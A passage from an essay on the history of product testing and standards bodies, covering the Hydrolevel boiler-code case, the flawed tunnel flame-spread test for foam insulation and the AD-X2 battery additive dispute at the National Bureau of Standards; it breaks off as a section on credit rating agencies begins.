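*P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)*

Here *P* is the highest pressure allowed, *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* is the thickness of the plate and *R* is the radius of the shell. *E* is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. *F* is the factor of safety, normally 5, so in theory the boiler should burst only at five times the permitted pressure. For a shell with a radius of 36 inches, made of half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a joint 70 per cent as strong as the plate, the limit is about 107 pounds per square inch.

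Most of this is physics that anyone can check, but the 5 is a judgement. A higher number would have made boilers safer but more expensive, so the committee had to decide how much safety was worth paying for.

The society had no power to make anyone follow its code. The code became binding in a state when the legislature or boiler board adopted it by reference, and boilers sold there then had to comply. According to the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, American manufacturers stamped boilers from 1916 to show that they complied. State and insurance inspectors could then look for the stamp. As more states adopted the code, manufacturers had less reason to build boilers that did not comply, even for customers in states that had not adopted it.

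By 1982 the boiler code had the force of law in 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces. In *ASME Engineers Facing Off*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader quotes a federal official who called the society's standards "the only game in town". Nader was concerned because this made it very important whether companies and their engineers dominated the society.

### A question with the answer built in

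Section IV of the code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which shuts off the fuel before the boiler can run dry and explode. The cutoff had to be placed so that it worked when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, a tube on the outside of the boiler that shows the water level.

McDonnell & Miller, a Chicago company, had dominated the market for decades with a cutoff that used a float. In 1965 a small firm, Hydrolevel, began making one with an electric probe. Boiling water surges up and down, so a probe could lose contact and cut off the fuel while the boiler still had plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a delay of sixty to ninety seconds to prevent this. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, decided to switch to Hydrolevel.

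John James, McDonnell & Miller's vice-president for research, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that wrote and interpreted Section IV. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice-president of the Hartford boiler insurance company. In March the two men had dinner in Chicago with other McDonnell & Miller executives, and the group decided to ask the society whether the code allowed a time delay. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981) records that James and Hardin drafted a letter that they expected would get a negative answer.

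The company's head of sales signed the letter, which did not mention Hydrolevel. It asked whether the cutoff had to work "immediately" at the lowest visible level, or whether a delay could let it work after the water had dropped out of sight. The letter left out that an installer can mount a delayed cutoff higher on the boiler, so that the delay runs out before the water reaches the bottom of the glass.

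The society's secretary for boilers, a full-time employee, passed the letter to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. Under the society's rules, a chairman could answer alone if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", and nobody reviewed that decision. Hardin, who had helped write the letter, also wrote the reply. It went out on 29 April on the society's stationery over the secretary's signature. It stated that the cutoff must operate "immediately and positively", and that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water. The appeals court pointed out that the second statement did not follow from the first, because the safety of a delay depended on where the cutoff was. The society's own lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that both the letter and the response were "loaded".

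McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel learned of the reply only in early 1972, from a former customer who had a copy, and asked the society for a correction. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp* describes what happened next. James had by then succeeded Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped draft a critical part of its answer, which confirmed part of Hardin's interpretation. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

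### Who answers for a volunteer?

Hydrolevel sued in August 1975, after James's part in the original letter became public. McDonnell & Miller and the Hartford company settled for about $800,000 between them. The society refused to settle because it had gained nothing from the scheme and thought paying would encourage other claims. In 1979 a jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the settlements, leaving $2.5 million, and tripled that to $7.5 million, as American competition law requires.

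The higher courts had to decide whether a society could be liable for two volunteers who had abused its procedures for their own purposes. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that it could. Justice Harry Blackmun based the decision on "apparent authority", the rule that an organisation is responsible for people it allows to speak in its name. Customers believed the letter because of the society's reputation for expertise in boiler safety, and they could not have known whose interests it served.

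Blackmun also considered the incentives each possible rule would create. If the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have reason to learn as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. If it were liable only when volunteers meant to help it, it would not be liable for those acting for themselves or their employers, who were the most likely to abuse their position. The society was best placed to prevent such abuse, so the Court held it liable to give it a reason to do so.

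Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, accused the majority of "making new law". He thought it unjust to impose triple damages on a non-profit body that had gained nothing, and feared that such damages could cripple organisations that did useful public work. He argued that a body with thousands of volunteers could hardly protect itself. Chief Justice Warren Burger voted with the majority but wanted a narrower ground, because the jury had been told to find the society liable only if it had ratified the scheme or its agents had acted in its interests. *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, a law-review comment on the case, called the result just but argued that a body that had taken all reasonable precautions ought to escape liability.

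The society could not have used that defence, because it had let one man answer a query without review. It survived the ruling, and Valve Magazine's *The American Society of Mechanical Engineers* reports that more than 100 countries now use the boiler code. In 2004 Congress partly addressed Powell's worry about triple damages by limiting them for standards bodies that give notice of their work.

At a second trial on damages, a jury awarded $1.1 million, or $3.3 million when tripled. The parties, who also disputed legal fees, settled for $4.75 million.

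The society began requiring at least five people to review an interpretation before it went out, and it published its replies to unusual queries every month. It also required committee members to sign a statement on conflicts of interest, a requirement still in its rules decades later (ASME, 2014).

None of these changes kept company engineers off the committees. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends their presence when the interests on a committee are balanced and everyone discloses them. The companies that made cutoffs had much of the knowledge about them, so a committee without their engineers would have known less. Publication was probably the most useful reform. Hydrolevel had every reason to read published notices closely, and it could have challenged the reply in the spring of 1971 if it had known about it.

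### The four questions

The Franklin Institute's committee appointed itself, and the Treasury accepted it. Judges and later the President appointed the steamboat inspectors, while factory owners could pick their own insurer. The engineers' society chose the members of its code committees, and until the 1980s a chairman could decide alone to answer a query that affected a competitor of his friends.

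The Treasury paid for the Institute's apparatus. Boat owners paid the inspectors of 1838 directly, and factory owners paid premiums to an insurer that would lose money if it passed a bad boiler. The people who wrote the code were volunteers, but many drew their salaries from companies that made or insured boilers. The society told them to act as individuals, but the case of James and Hardin shows that this instruction did little without someone to enforce it.

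Anyone with a workshop could repeat the Institute's experiments, and anyone who had a ruler and knew the strength of the steel could check a boiler against the formula. But few people could see a crack inside a lap seam. Replies to queries about the code went only to the person who asked, so the firm with the best reason to check Hardin's answer did not see it for most of a year.

When the Evans guard failed, engineers had to fight the Treasury for years to get rid of the device. When a boiler that Hartford had insured exploded, the company paid its customer under their existing contract. Hydrolevel asked the engineers' society for a correction, received one that its rival's vice-president had helped to write, and had to go to court for compensation.

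## Underwriters Laboratories and a fire test that misled

In 1893 Chicago held the World's Columbian Exposition, where visitors could see 100,000 Edison light bulbs in the Palace of Electricity. According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the building, and the city's fire insurers wanted to know whether the wiring was starting them. As the boiler insurers had done, they turned to an engineer, asking William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer in his mid-twenties, to find out.

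*Our History*, by UL Research Institutes, one of the organisations that grew out of Merrill's work, reports that the fair had no major electrical fire. Both accounts may be true if the fires in the jute stayed small. Brady's *129 Years* reports that Merrill then opened a laboratory in downtown Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for an insurer).

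Insurers and equipment makers paid for the early experiments, according to *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a Scientific American article that UL sponsored. Insurers lost money when a switch or lamp started a fire, but they covered thousands of buildings and could not examine every device in them. A shared laboratory could examine each design once for all the insurers.

A manufacturer whose product passed could show the result to insurers, city inspectors and shops across the country instead of persuading each one separately. The result might also help the manufacturer in court. A 1980 report on the certification industry by the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, listed use by regulators and protection against product liability among the purposes of certification.

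### What a label covers

UL's published standard for fire extinguishers, for example, sets out how an extinguisher must be built and what it must be able to do. The manufacturer sends in a sample, and UL's engineers test it against the standard. If it passes, the manufacturer may put the UL label on the extinguishers it goes on to make. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that these match the sample.

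UL visits factories because a test shows only that one extinguisher worked. A manufacturer could build that one carefully and then cut costs on the rest. An inspector who arrives unannounced can compare the goods on the production line with UL's description of the sample and send some back for testing. If the goods differ from the sample, UL can stop the manufacturer from using the label.

Merrill started the label service in 1906. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the idea partly to a December 1903 fire that killed about 600 people, after which Merrill was apparently struck by how easily people could sell bogus fire equipment. By 1923, more than six million extinguishers had a UL label.

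Inspectors can catch a manufacturer who cheats by visiting the factory, but they can't find a fault in the standard that way. If the test is a poor guide to safety, every item can match the sample and still be dangerous. UL and other standards bodies had this problem with a test for building materials.

### A tunnel lined with red oak

In the first half of the twentieth century, several large fires killed many people by spreading quickly along the walls and ceilings of buildings. In the 1940s, UL's Albert Steiner developed a test to compare how fast flames spread over different lining materials. UL published the method in 1950, and the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a standards body, provisionally adopted it as E84 the same year. *NBS Technical Note 945*, a 1977 National Bureau of Standards study by the fire researcher William Parker, reports that the test later became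 part of all four of the model building codes that American cities and states copied into law.

The test takes place in a tunnel 25 feet long, 18 inches wide and a foot high. A 24-foot strip of the material forms most of the ceiling. Two gas burners at one end send a flame about four and a half feet along it, while a fan draws air through at a slow walking pace. For ten minutes an operator watches through windows in the side and records how far the flame travels beyond the burners' own flame. The scale sets asbestos-cement board, which does not burn, at 0 and red oak flooring at 100. Building codes generally treated a score of 25 or less as a sign of high fire safety.

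The tunnel test worked fairly well for traditional building materials. Parker (1983), in *An Assessment of Correlations Between Laboratory and Full Scale Experiments*, compared tunnel scores with the results of fires in full-size rooms lined wholly or partly with the same materials. When researchers lined the walls and ceiling of a corner with each of five materials in turn, the tunnel scores ranked the materials in the same order as the room temperatures did. The match was weaker in other trials, and almost disappeared when researchers varied the wall material under an acoustic tile ceiling. The test could still identify an unusually dangerous conventional material, which was its main purpose.

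In the late 1960s, the standard gained an appendix on how to mount materials that could not support themselves. Laboratories could now test loose insulation, sprayed fibre, adhesives, piping and floor coverings in a tunnel designed for wall and ceiling linings. Builders were also using more plastic foam insulation, mainly polyurethane and polystyrene, and some foams scored 25 or less.

### Why foam did well in the tunnel

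Foam is mostly trapped gas, so it conducts heat badly. When a flame touches oak, much of the heat soaks into the wood, and the surface takes time to get hot enough to give off vapour that burns. On foam the heat stays at the surface, which can reach that point within seconds. But a thin layer of foam contains little fuel. In the tunnel, the part above the burners could flare up and burn away or char. Farther along, the burners supplied much less heat, and the burning foam had to heat the next stretch largely by itself. The brick floor and walls below it did not burn, and the fan carried its hot gases out of the far end, so the flame often raced forward and then stopped.

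In a room lined with foam, each burning surface heats the others. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling and radiates heat back down, while the foam keeps heat from escaping through the walls. Soon everything that can burn gives off vapour, and the whole room catches fire almost at once, which is called flashover. Manufacturers added flame retardants to many foams. These chemicals could keep a small flame from spreading but could not withstand that much heat.

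Parker's measurements in the tunnel support this explanation. Two feet from the burners, the heat reaching the ceiling was as high as 6.3 watts per square centimetre, about sixty times that of full sunlight, but the burners heated only a short stretch that strongly. He found that a lack of oxygen did not seem to be the main reason the flame stopped. He cautiously concluded that foam behaved differently in a room mainly because the heat reached it in a different pattern.

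Some plastics also did well because they melted and sagged or dripped from the tunnel's ceiling, away from the flame. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration's *Recommended Fire Safety Practices for Rail Transit Materials Selection* (1984) gave this as one reason not to use the tunnel to choose materials for trains.

The scoring made matters worse. Until 1976, if the flame stopped before the end of the tunnel, the score depended only on how far it had gone. An operator could watch a flame shoot along a piece of foam in seconds and still have to give it a low score because it went out halfway. ASTM then adopted a formula that took time into account. For the lower part of the scale it is

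*score = 0.515 × A*

Here *A* is the area under a graph of the flame's distance, in feet, against time, in minutes. If the flame takes the full ten minutes to spread steadily to the end of the tunnel, 19.5 feet beyond the burner flame, the area is a triangle of 97.5 and the score is 50. If the flame covers half that distance in a few seconds and then stops, the area is a rectangle of almost the same size, and the score is again 50. In a real building, people might have ten minutes to escape the first fire but only seconds to escape the second.

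Canada's National Research Council, which had noticed the low scores of some foams, chose a formula based on speed:

*score = 5550 × d / t*

In this formula *d* is the greatest distance the flame reaches, in metres, and *t* is the number of seconds it takes to get there. Suppose a flame spreads three metres in thirty seconds and then stops. The American formula gives it 49, a better rating than red oak's, and the Canadian formula gives it 555.

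### The fires and the complaint

Several disastrous fires in the early 1970s broke out in rooms lined with foam that contained flame retardants. *Center for Fire Research in the 70s*, a history of the National Bureau of Standards' work on fire, recounts that both the tunnel test and smaller laboratory tests had rated such foams as safe. Parker, more cautiously, wrote in a 1977 study that the scores of the foams in these fires were undetermined, so the fires alone did not prove that a foam with a good score had killed anyone. Stronger evidence against the tunnel test came from experiments at the University of California and at Factory Mutual, an insurers' research organisation. Researchers there set fire to corners lined with foams that had good (low) scores, and the fires grew quickly.

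In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising in the United States, issued a complaint against foam manufacturers, their trade body (the Society of the Plastics Industry) and ASTM. The commission objected to sellers describing foams as "non-burning" or "self-extinguishing" based on laboratory tests. Materials Engineering's *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973) reported the complaint to companies that used these materials. It was remarkable that the complaint named ASTM, which sold no foam and had only published the tests.

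The case was settled in 1974, so no court decided whether ASTM had done anything wrong. Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974) reported that users of the products would receive a warning. From then on, companies that quoted a flame-spread score had to add that it was not meant to show how dangerous the material would be in a real fire. According to PFA, a trade association of foam producers, the manufacturers also agreed to spend $5 million on research over five years.

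Twenty-five manufacturers paid for this research, but they did not control it directly. The settlement set up a charitable trust, the Products Research Committee, with members from industry, testing laboratories, government and universities. John Lyons, who ran fire research at the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee. It had to work out why the tests had failed, whether they could be fixed and whether foam needed new ones. Robertson (1981), in *Fire research on cellular plastics*, records that the Bureau gave away copies of the committee's 213-page final report.

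### Burning whole rooms

The new research confirmed that heat radiating back from a room's surfaces was critical to how fast a fire grew. The most direct way to test a lining was therefore to put it in a room and set fire to it.

UL's own engineers lined an 8-by-12-foot room with each material and lit a 20-pound stack of wood in a corner. Two foams with tunnel scores of 22 and 23 reached flashover much sooner than plywood with a score of 178. The tunnel test had put the foams in the best class and the plywood two classes below them. The problem extended to plywood treated with flame retardant. It had a score of 25, yet the temperature at the top of the doorway reached 715°C and the edge of the doorway caught fire after about six and a half minutes.

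At the University of California, Brady Williamson and colleagues developed a standard version of the room test. They worked with Parker on a way to measure how much heat a burning room gives off. A hood outside the doorway collects the smoke, and instruments measure how much oxygen is missing from it. Most materials release about the same amount of heat per kilogram of oxygen they use, so the missing oxygen can be used to calculate the fire's heat. One model building code specified a room test, and ASTM published its own proposed method in 1982 (Lee 1985).

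Building codes now require foam either to be covered with a safer material, such as plasterboard, or to pass a room test. That was a substantial correction, but American codes still required a tunnel test score for foam insulation, as Hoff (2013) confirms in an article defending fire tests and flame retardants for it. *Healthier Insulation*, by the Green Science Policy Institute, which campaigns against harmful chemicals, argues that manufacturers add flame retardants to pass a test that does not measure foam accurately, and that the chemicals have no benefit in many of foam's uses, such as behind plasterboard.

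The campaigners have a good case where plasterboard covers the foam. During construction or renovation, though, the foam is often bare and welding torches may be nearby. *Wall Insulation Products* (Babrauskas, 1996) tested bare insulation with those conditions in mind. One polystyrene foam had the best German rating open to a combustible product. In the room test, it produced a fire of more than 5 megawatts from a burner that never exceeded 0.3 megawatts, and the researchers had to put it out. The German rating came from a different test, so the tunnel was not the only method that overrated foam. Builders need protection from bare foam, and a good score on a small test is weak evidence that they have it.

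### Was the test to blame?

The standards bodies argued that the test measured what they said it measured, and that sellers had overstated the result. The tunnel compared how flames moved along a ceiling under fixed conditions. Testing foam in it did not make it less accurate, and ASTM had no power over what sellers wrote in their brochures. Parker also thought that no single test could rank materials correctly for every room, because the order changes with the size of the first flame and the position of the lining.

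A test can measure one thing accurately and still be a bad guide to another. The tunnel's designers wanted to know how dangerous a lining was in a building, but they measured how far a flame went in a tunnel. Linings made of traditional materials tended to be dangerous in a building if flames spread far along them in the tunnel, but this relationship didn't hold for foam, although the tunnel worked exactly as before. The same thing can happen with any test that people apply to something new, because its record of success comes entirely from the old cases. Chapman's *Fire Tests on Plasterboard/Cellular Plastics Insulating Panels* describes a British housing authority that allowed only one rigid foam in its wall panels because of that foam's test results, and warns that people sometimes interpret small fire tests "beyond their significance".

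But the defence does not explain why so many people had read the score as a measure of danger. UL had developed the tunnel to give building materials a "fire hazard classification", and the codes used its scores to determine what people could put on their walls. Anyos noted in *A Report to the National Commission on Fire Prevention and Control*, written for the plastics industry in 1972, that officials relied on test results when accepting materials. This use had made the test important, so it could hardly have surprised the standards bodies.

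The standards bodies also had a chance to notice the problem. They encouraged people to test new kinds of material by adding instructions for mounting them, and they should first have checked that the scores still matched what happened in rooms. Parker pointed out that operators could see foam's potential for rapid fire spread during the test, though the score did not adequately reflect it. The standards bodies were responsible for letting the test's use expand faster than the evidence for it, though not for the sellers' claims. UL deserves some credit for burning rooms and reporting results that reflected badly on a test it had invented.

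The disclaimer in the settlement was accurate, but it was a weak remedy. It explained only what a number did not mean, and builders and officials still needed to know which foams were dangerous. It was also easy to leave out. In 1984 someone asked the Urban Mass Transportation Administration to include it in its advice on train materials, which was based on a different flame-spread test. The agency refused, saying that the context was different and that the disclaimer would not affect how it used the test.

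### The four questions

Manufacturers decided whether to seek UL's label, and UL chose the engineers and inspectors who judged their products. For the tunnel test, manufacturers could also go to other laboratories. When researchers sent the same materials to eleven tunnels, the standard deviation of one material's flame-spread scores was 43 per cent of the average. A company could therefore have gained from shopping around, though this does not show that any did. The people who ran the tunnels, who knew the test best but had invested in the equipment, also considered changes to the standard through an ASTM committee.

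Insurers and manufacturers paid for Merrill's first experiments, and UL later depended on fees from the companies whose products it tested. Those companies could not simply buy a pass, because a label that appeared on bad products would soon have been worthless to all of them. But neither UL nor its customers had much financial reason to ask whether a profitable test still measured the right thing. Manufacturers who were settling a government complaint paid for the research that answered this question.

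Anyone could read the standard, and a laboratory with a tunnel could repeat the test, but that would only have produced another low score for foam. To find the error, someone had to burn foam in a room or a corner, which was expensive but needed no permission from UL or ASTM. The university researchers and insurers' laboratory that did this had no stake in the tunnel's reputation.

After the error became known, the manufacturers paid for research, users received a warning, and the codes required a protective covering or a more realistic test. It took a federal complaint to bring about these changes, even though corner fire tests had already provided the evidence. Four decades later, American builders still needed a tunnel score for foam insulation.

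## The US National Bureau of Standards and the battery additive dispute

The National Bureau of Standards, where Parker studied UL's tunnel test in the 1970s, went through a fiercer dispute about testing in the early 1950s. It correctly found that a battery additive did not work, and a cabinet secretary forced out the Bureau's director.

### What the Bureau did

Congress set up the Bureau in 1901 to keep the national standards for measurements such as length and mass. Manufacturers sent the Bureau their measuring blocks for checking, so that an inch in one factory matched an inch in another. Government departments used its laboratories to check that they had received what they paid for, and more than half of this testing was of cement. The Bureau's successor, NIST, now houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

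The Bureau could not ban anything. It rarely tested brand-name products unless another agency asked, and it did not publish those results. But people gave its findings great weight. In 1942 it tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella and at first rated two of four painted walls "excellent". The Bureau had marked this report confidential, but a New York City board printed it in full and approved the paint, without mentioning later tests in which the walls did worse. After two magazines praised Aquella, more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau about it. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, describes this episode and gives a detailed account of the battery dispute.

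### Ritchie's powder

A car battery of the time held lead plates in dilute sulphuric acid. As it ran down, fine crystals of lead sulphate formed on the plates, and charging turned them back into active material. If the battery was left uncharged for months, the crystals grew large and hard, which made the battery difficult to charge. Slow, repeated charging could often restore it.

Inventors had sold powders and liquids for reviving batteries since at least 1915. The Bureau began testing them in 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued a leaflet that dismissed them as a class and named no brands.

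Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. It was a mixture of magnesium and sodium sulphates (Epsom and Glauber's salts). His consultant Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemistry professor and co-author of a standard textbook, believed it worked differently from the ordinary salts.

In 1948 the Bureau declined to test AD-X2, because it did not test products for private companies and had already tested similar mixtures. Ritchie complained to a senator, with some justification, that the Bureau was condemning his product "without the benefit of trial". George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, tested AD-X2 in early 1949, found no benefit and told nobody outside the Bureau. When someone asked him that June to test it, he cited the policy against testing commercial products and did not mention that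 he had already done so.

The Federal Trade Commission asked for tests in March 1950. That August the Bureau broke its own rule about brand names by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that campaigned against false advertising, announce that AD-X2 had failed. The announcement helped Ritchie at first, because *Newsweek* and several trade magazines took his side. But in January 1951 the Bureau published its evidence on additives of this type, and his quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of the year.

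Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators. Between July and December 1951, twenty-eight senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau. Meanwhile the Post Office, which suspected Ritchie of mail fraud, asked for tests of its own.

### The test of June 1952

Allen Astin, who became acting director in the autumn of 1951, hoped to settle the dispute with a test that Ritchie had helped to design. Astin supervised the test himself, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes what he and his staff did.

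They obtained 25 bus batteries that had been in storage for about four years. Ritchie approved 16 of them as badly sulphated but otherwise sound, and a battery shop rewired each one as a pair of smaller batteries. In five pairs both batteries got the powder, in another five neither did, and in the remaining six only one did. Astin assigned the treatments using a table of random numbers and added the powder with one helper from outside the battery laboratory. Only he knew which batteries contained it, so the staff who took the readings could not favour either side.

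The staff charged all the batteries for about four days. They recorded the temperature and the density of the acid, which rises as a battery takes a charge. Then they discharged 22 of them, starting at 300 amps, roughly the current needed to start an engine. They added up the energy each battery delivered. Nine judges, including Ritchie, inspected plates from the other ten without knowing which had been treated.

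The staff discharged six pairs in which both batteries had been treated alike. The three treated pairs delivered an average of 411 watt-hours and the three untreated pairs 401. The Bureau's statisticians asked how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Six pairs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 6 of these the "treated" group leads by at least as much as it did in the test. So if the powder did nothing, random assignment would give the treated group a lead at least this large 30 per cent of the time.

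The comparison within pairs was more precise because both batteries in a pair came from the same original battery. The untreated batteries delivered 212.3 watt-hours on average and the treated ones 211.5. Given the margin of error, a benefit of more than about 2 per cent is unlikely. At 300 amps the untreated batteries did slightly better, and the judges found no significant difference between the plates of the treated and untreated batteries.

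Ritchie rejected the result. He had wanted the staff to replace some of the acid with water whenever its density passed 1.280. The Bureau feared that this would treat batteries with and without the powder differently, because the powder made the acid denser, so it raised the limit to 1.325. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed, but nobody had put it in writing, and Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation". His complaint had some substance, because on two of the three charging lines the acid ended at about 1.31 on average, with or without the powder, which was dense enough to require dilution under his limit but not under the Bureau's. But the Bureau also tested AD-X2 by Randall's own procedure that year, for the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission, and again found no benefit.

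### Why satisfied customers were weak evidence

Ritchie had many happy customers, some of them experienced battery technicians. The historian Martin (2025) explains that the directions for AD-X2 told users to clean the terminals, top up and stir the acid, and charge the battery slowly. These steps alone could revive a weak battery. Few customers gave an untreated battery the same care for comparison.

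In the 1952 test, old batteries without the powder charged well. Astin later told the Senate that if he had put AD-X2 in all of them, he would have had the same experience as most of its supporters. Some of the more formal evidence had the same weakness. Two of the six main military sites that tried AD-X2 reported good results, but the military pointed out that one of them had not shown that a slow charge alone would have done less.

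Ritchie's best scientific support seemed to come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which tested AD-X2 at the request of the Senate's small business committee. MIT reported that the powder had effects but did not judge whether they were useful. In December 1952 the committee issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist who advised both Ritchie and the committee, called the powder's value proven "beyond reasonable doubt". The committee left out a comment by one of the MIT scientists that he could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use.

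The Bureau repeated MIT's work and found that MIT had used very weak acid, like that in a nearly dead battery. The Bureau could reproduce only one of the eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. Ordinary Epsom and Glauber's salts had the same effect.

### The case against the Bureau

On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent". By then the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, had appointed Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, as secretary of commerce, which put him in charge of the Bureau. Weeks was a director of a company that had bought a $1,300 replacement for a worn-out battery, and AD-X2 dealers had then got the old one working again. He helped persuade the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order after three days.

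Astin tried to see Weeks but never got a meeting. On 24 March an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, asked Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told the small business committee that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", because it ignored "the play of the market place".

Weeks's strongest argument was about the Bureau's power over small manufacturers. The Bureau said it neither approved nor condemned products, but its findings could lead other agencies to stop a man's mail or forbid his advertising. A small manufacturer without money or experience in Washington could do little about it. The Bureau had also treated Ritchie badly in some ways. It had dismissed his product before testing it. Test results belonged to the agency that had ordered them, so he could not get the details of tests the government was using against him. And after Astin and Laidler quarrelled in July 1952,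 one of Astin's deputies sent Laidler's criticisms of the Bureau to the head of his university department, which looks like an attempt to pressure a critic.

Ritchie was entitled to a fairer hearing, but none of this showed that AD-X2 worked. As evidence that it did, Weeks relied on customer testimonials and on field tests by a commercial laboratory, the U.S. Testing Company. Physics Today reported in 1953 that he thought these tests made the testimonials credible. An Army field test of 200 batteries, with untreated cells for comparison, had found no benefit.

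Senator Edward Thye, who chaired hearings on the dispute in June, said that people who kept buying AD-X2 "can't be all fools". Buyers could see that a battery worked, but not whether it would have worked without AD-X2, so their repeat purchases were weaker evidence than they would be for a product people can judge for themselves, such as a chair. Astin explained that laboratory tests could answer this question more accurately than field tests, because fewer other things varied. When senators asked why so many businessmen had not noticed that the powder was useless, he said only that finding out would take market research. Martin thinks the senators' question was reasonable. The committee concluded that nobody had settled whether AD-X2 worked.

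### Protest and review

News of the dismissal broke on 31 March. Three days later, according to History Today's *AD-X2*, staff arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. As many as 400 employees threatened to leave, and many had job offers elsewhere. The American Physical Society and other scientific bodies protested to the government.

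The staff's threat to leave was serious because the Bureau did so much military work. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* records that the military supplied 80 per cent of the Bureau's budget in the 1952 fiscal year. The head of its weapons research warned that the dismissal had put his whole programme in "extreme jeopardy".

On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences examined the Bureau and its tests of AD-X2. Astin had proposed such a review before his dismissal, but Weeks had not replied. In the autumn an eleven-man committee appointed by the Academy called the tests "excellent" and found that the evidence supported the Bureau's view of AD-X2 as "without merit", as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported. Weeks kept Astin, who ran the Bureau until 1969.

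Ritchie also won when the Post Office cancelled its fraud order. It could not prove that he had meant to deceive anyone, and it cited the Senate committee's view that the question was still open. The decision did not contradict the Academy, because Ritchie could have believed in AD-X2 even if it was useless. But it left the additive on the market, and Ritchie promised to "pour this material in every battery in the United States".

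In April 1953 the Commerce Department told the Bureau to withhold everything it had written about battery additives, so buyers could no longer get the Bureau's side of the dispute. Staff stored the copies in an attic. As far as NIST could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. The Bureau's full account of the 1952 test is stamped as approved for public release in October 2015.

The Bureau was protected by tests that others could repeat, outside scientists willing to review them, and staff who were ready to leave. The protest and threatened resignations came first and kept Astin in his job long enough for the reviewers to report. This pressure might have achieved less at a laboratory whose staff the government could easily replace. The Bureau also could not count on outsiders to defend its director. Martin found that members of its official visiting committee first considered using the dispute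 to install someone they liked better.

Even together, these protections could not make senators believe the results or the Post Office act on them. They also could not have stopped a government determined to close the Bureau, as the French Convention had closed the Paris Academy. The dispute contributed to a decision to move 2,000 of the Bureau's staff to new military laboratories.

### The four questions

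Government agencies decided which products to send to the Bureau, and the president could dismiss its director. Ritchie could not choose another examiner, but he helped design the 1952 test and approved the batteries. The Academy picked the reviewers at Weeks's request.

The agencies that ordered tests paid for them. All the Bureau's work for regulators cost less than $25,000 a year, so the Bureau had no financial reason to fail AD-X2. But it depended on government funding, and a cabinet member disliked the result.

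Anyone with old batteries and a packet of AD-X2 could repeat the tests, and MIT and several military laboratories ran their own. Checking the Bureau's figures was harder, because the Bureau withheld the results of tests it had done for other agencies, and the Commerce Department later restricted access to the rest.

The Bureau's finding on AD-X2 survived review, but its early rating of Aquella had been too favorable. The Bureau had worse results by June 1943 but sent them to the New York board only two years later, after learning that the board had printed the first report. In less than a month, Weeks let Astin stay on, under pressure from people he needed to keep.

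## Credit rating agencies and the evidence on who should pay

Jess Ritchie did not pay the National Bureau of Standards to test his battery powder, but a company that wants a credit rating usually pays the agency that rates it. Economists have studied how this affects the ratings, and four of them tested a different arrangement with pollution auditors in India.

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three largest agencies, uses grades that run from AAA, the best, down through AA, A, BBB and BB.

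### From credit reports to Moody's manual

American wholesalers in the early nineteenth century often sold goods on credit to shopkeepers they had never met. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant, founded the Mercantile Agency, which gathered reports on shopkeepers from correspondents around the country and sold them to wholesalers. Railways later borrowed from distant investors. From 1868 Henry Varnum Poor published a yearly manual of railway companies' finances, but readers had to work out for themselves which companies were sound.

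In 1909 John Moody began publishing grades for railway bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. He and his later competitors sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals (White 2010, *The Credit Rating Agencies*). No law required anyone to use the ratings, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that Moody's first ratings changed bond yields, the returns that buyers earn at the current price. This is good evidence that investors believed him, because they were risking their own money on his grades.

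### How ratings became compulsory

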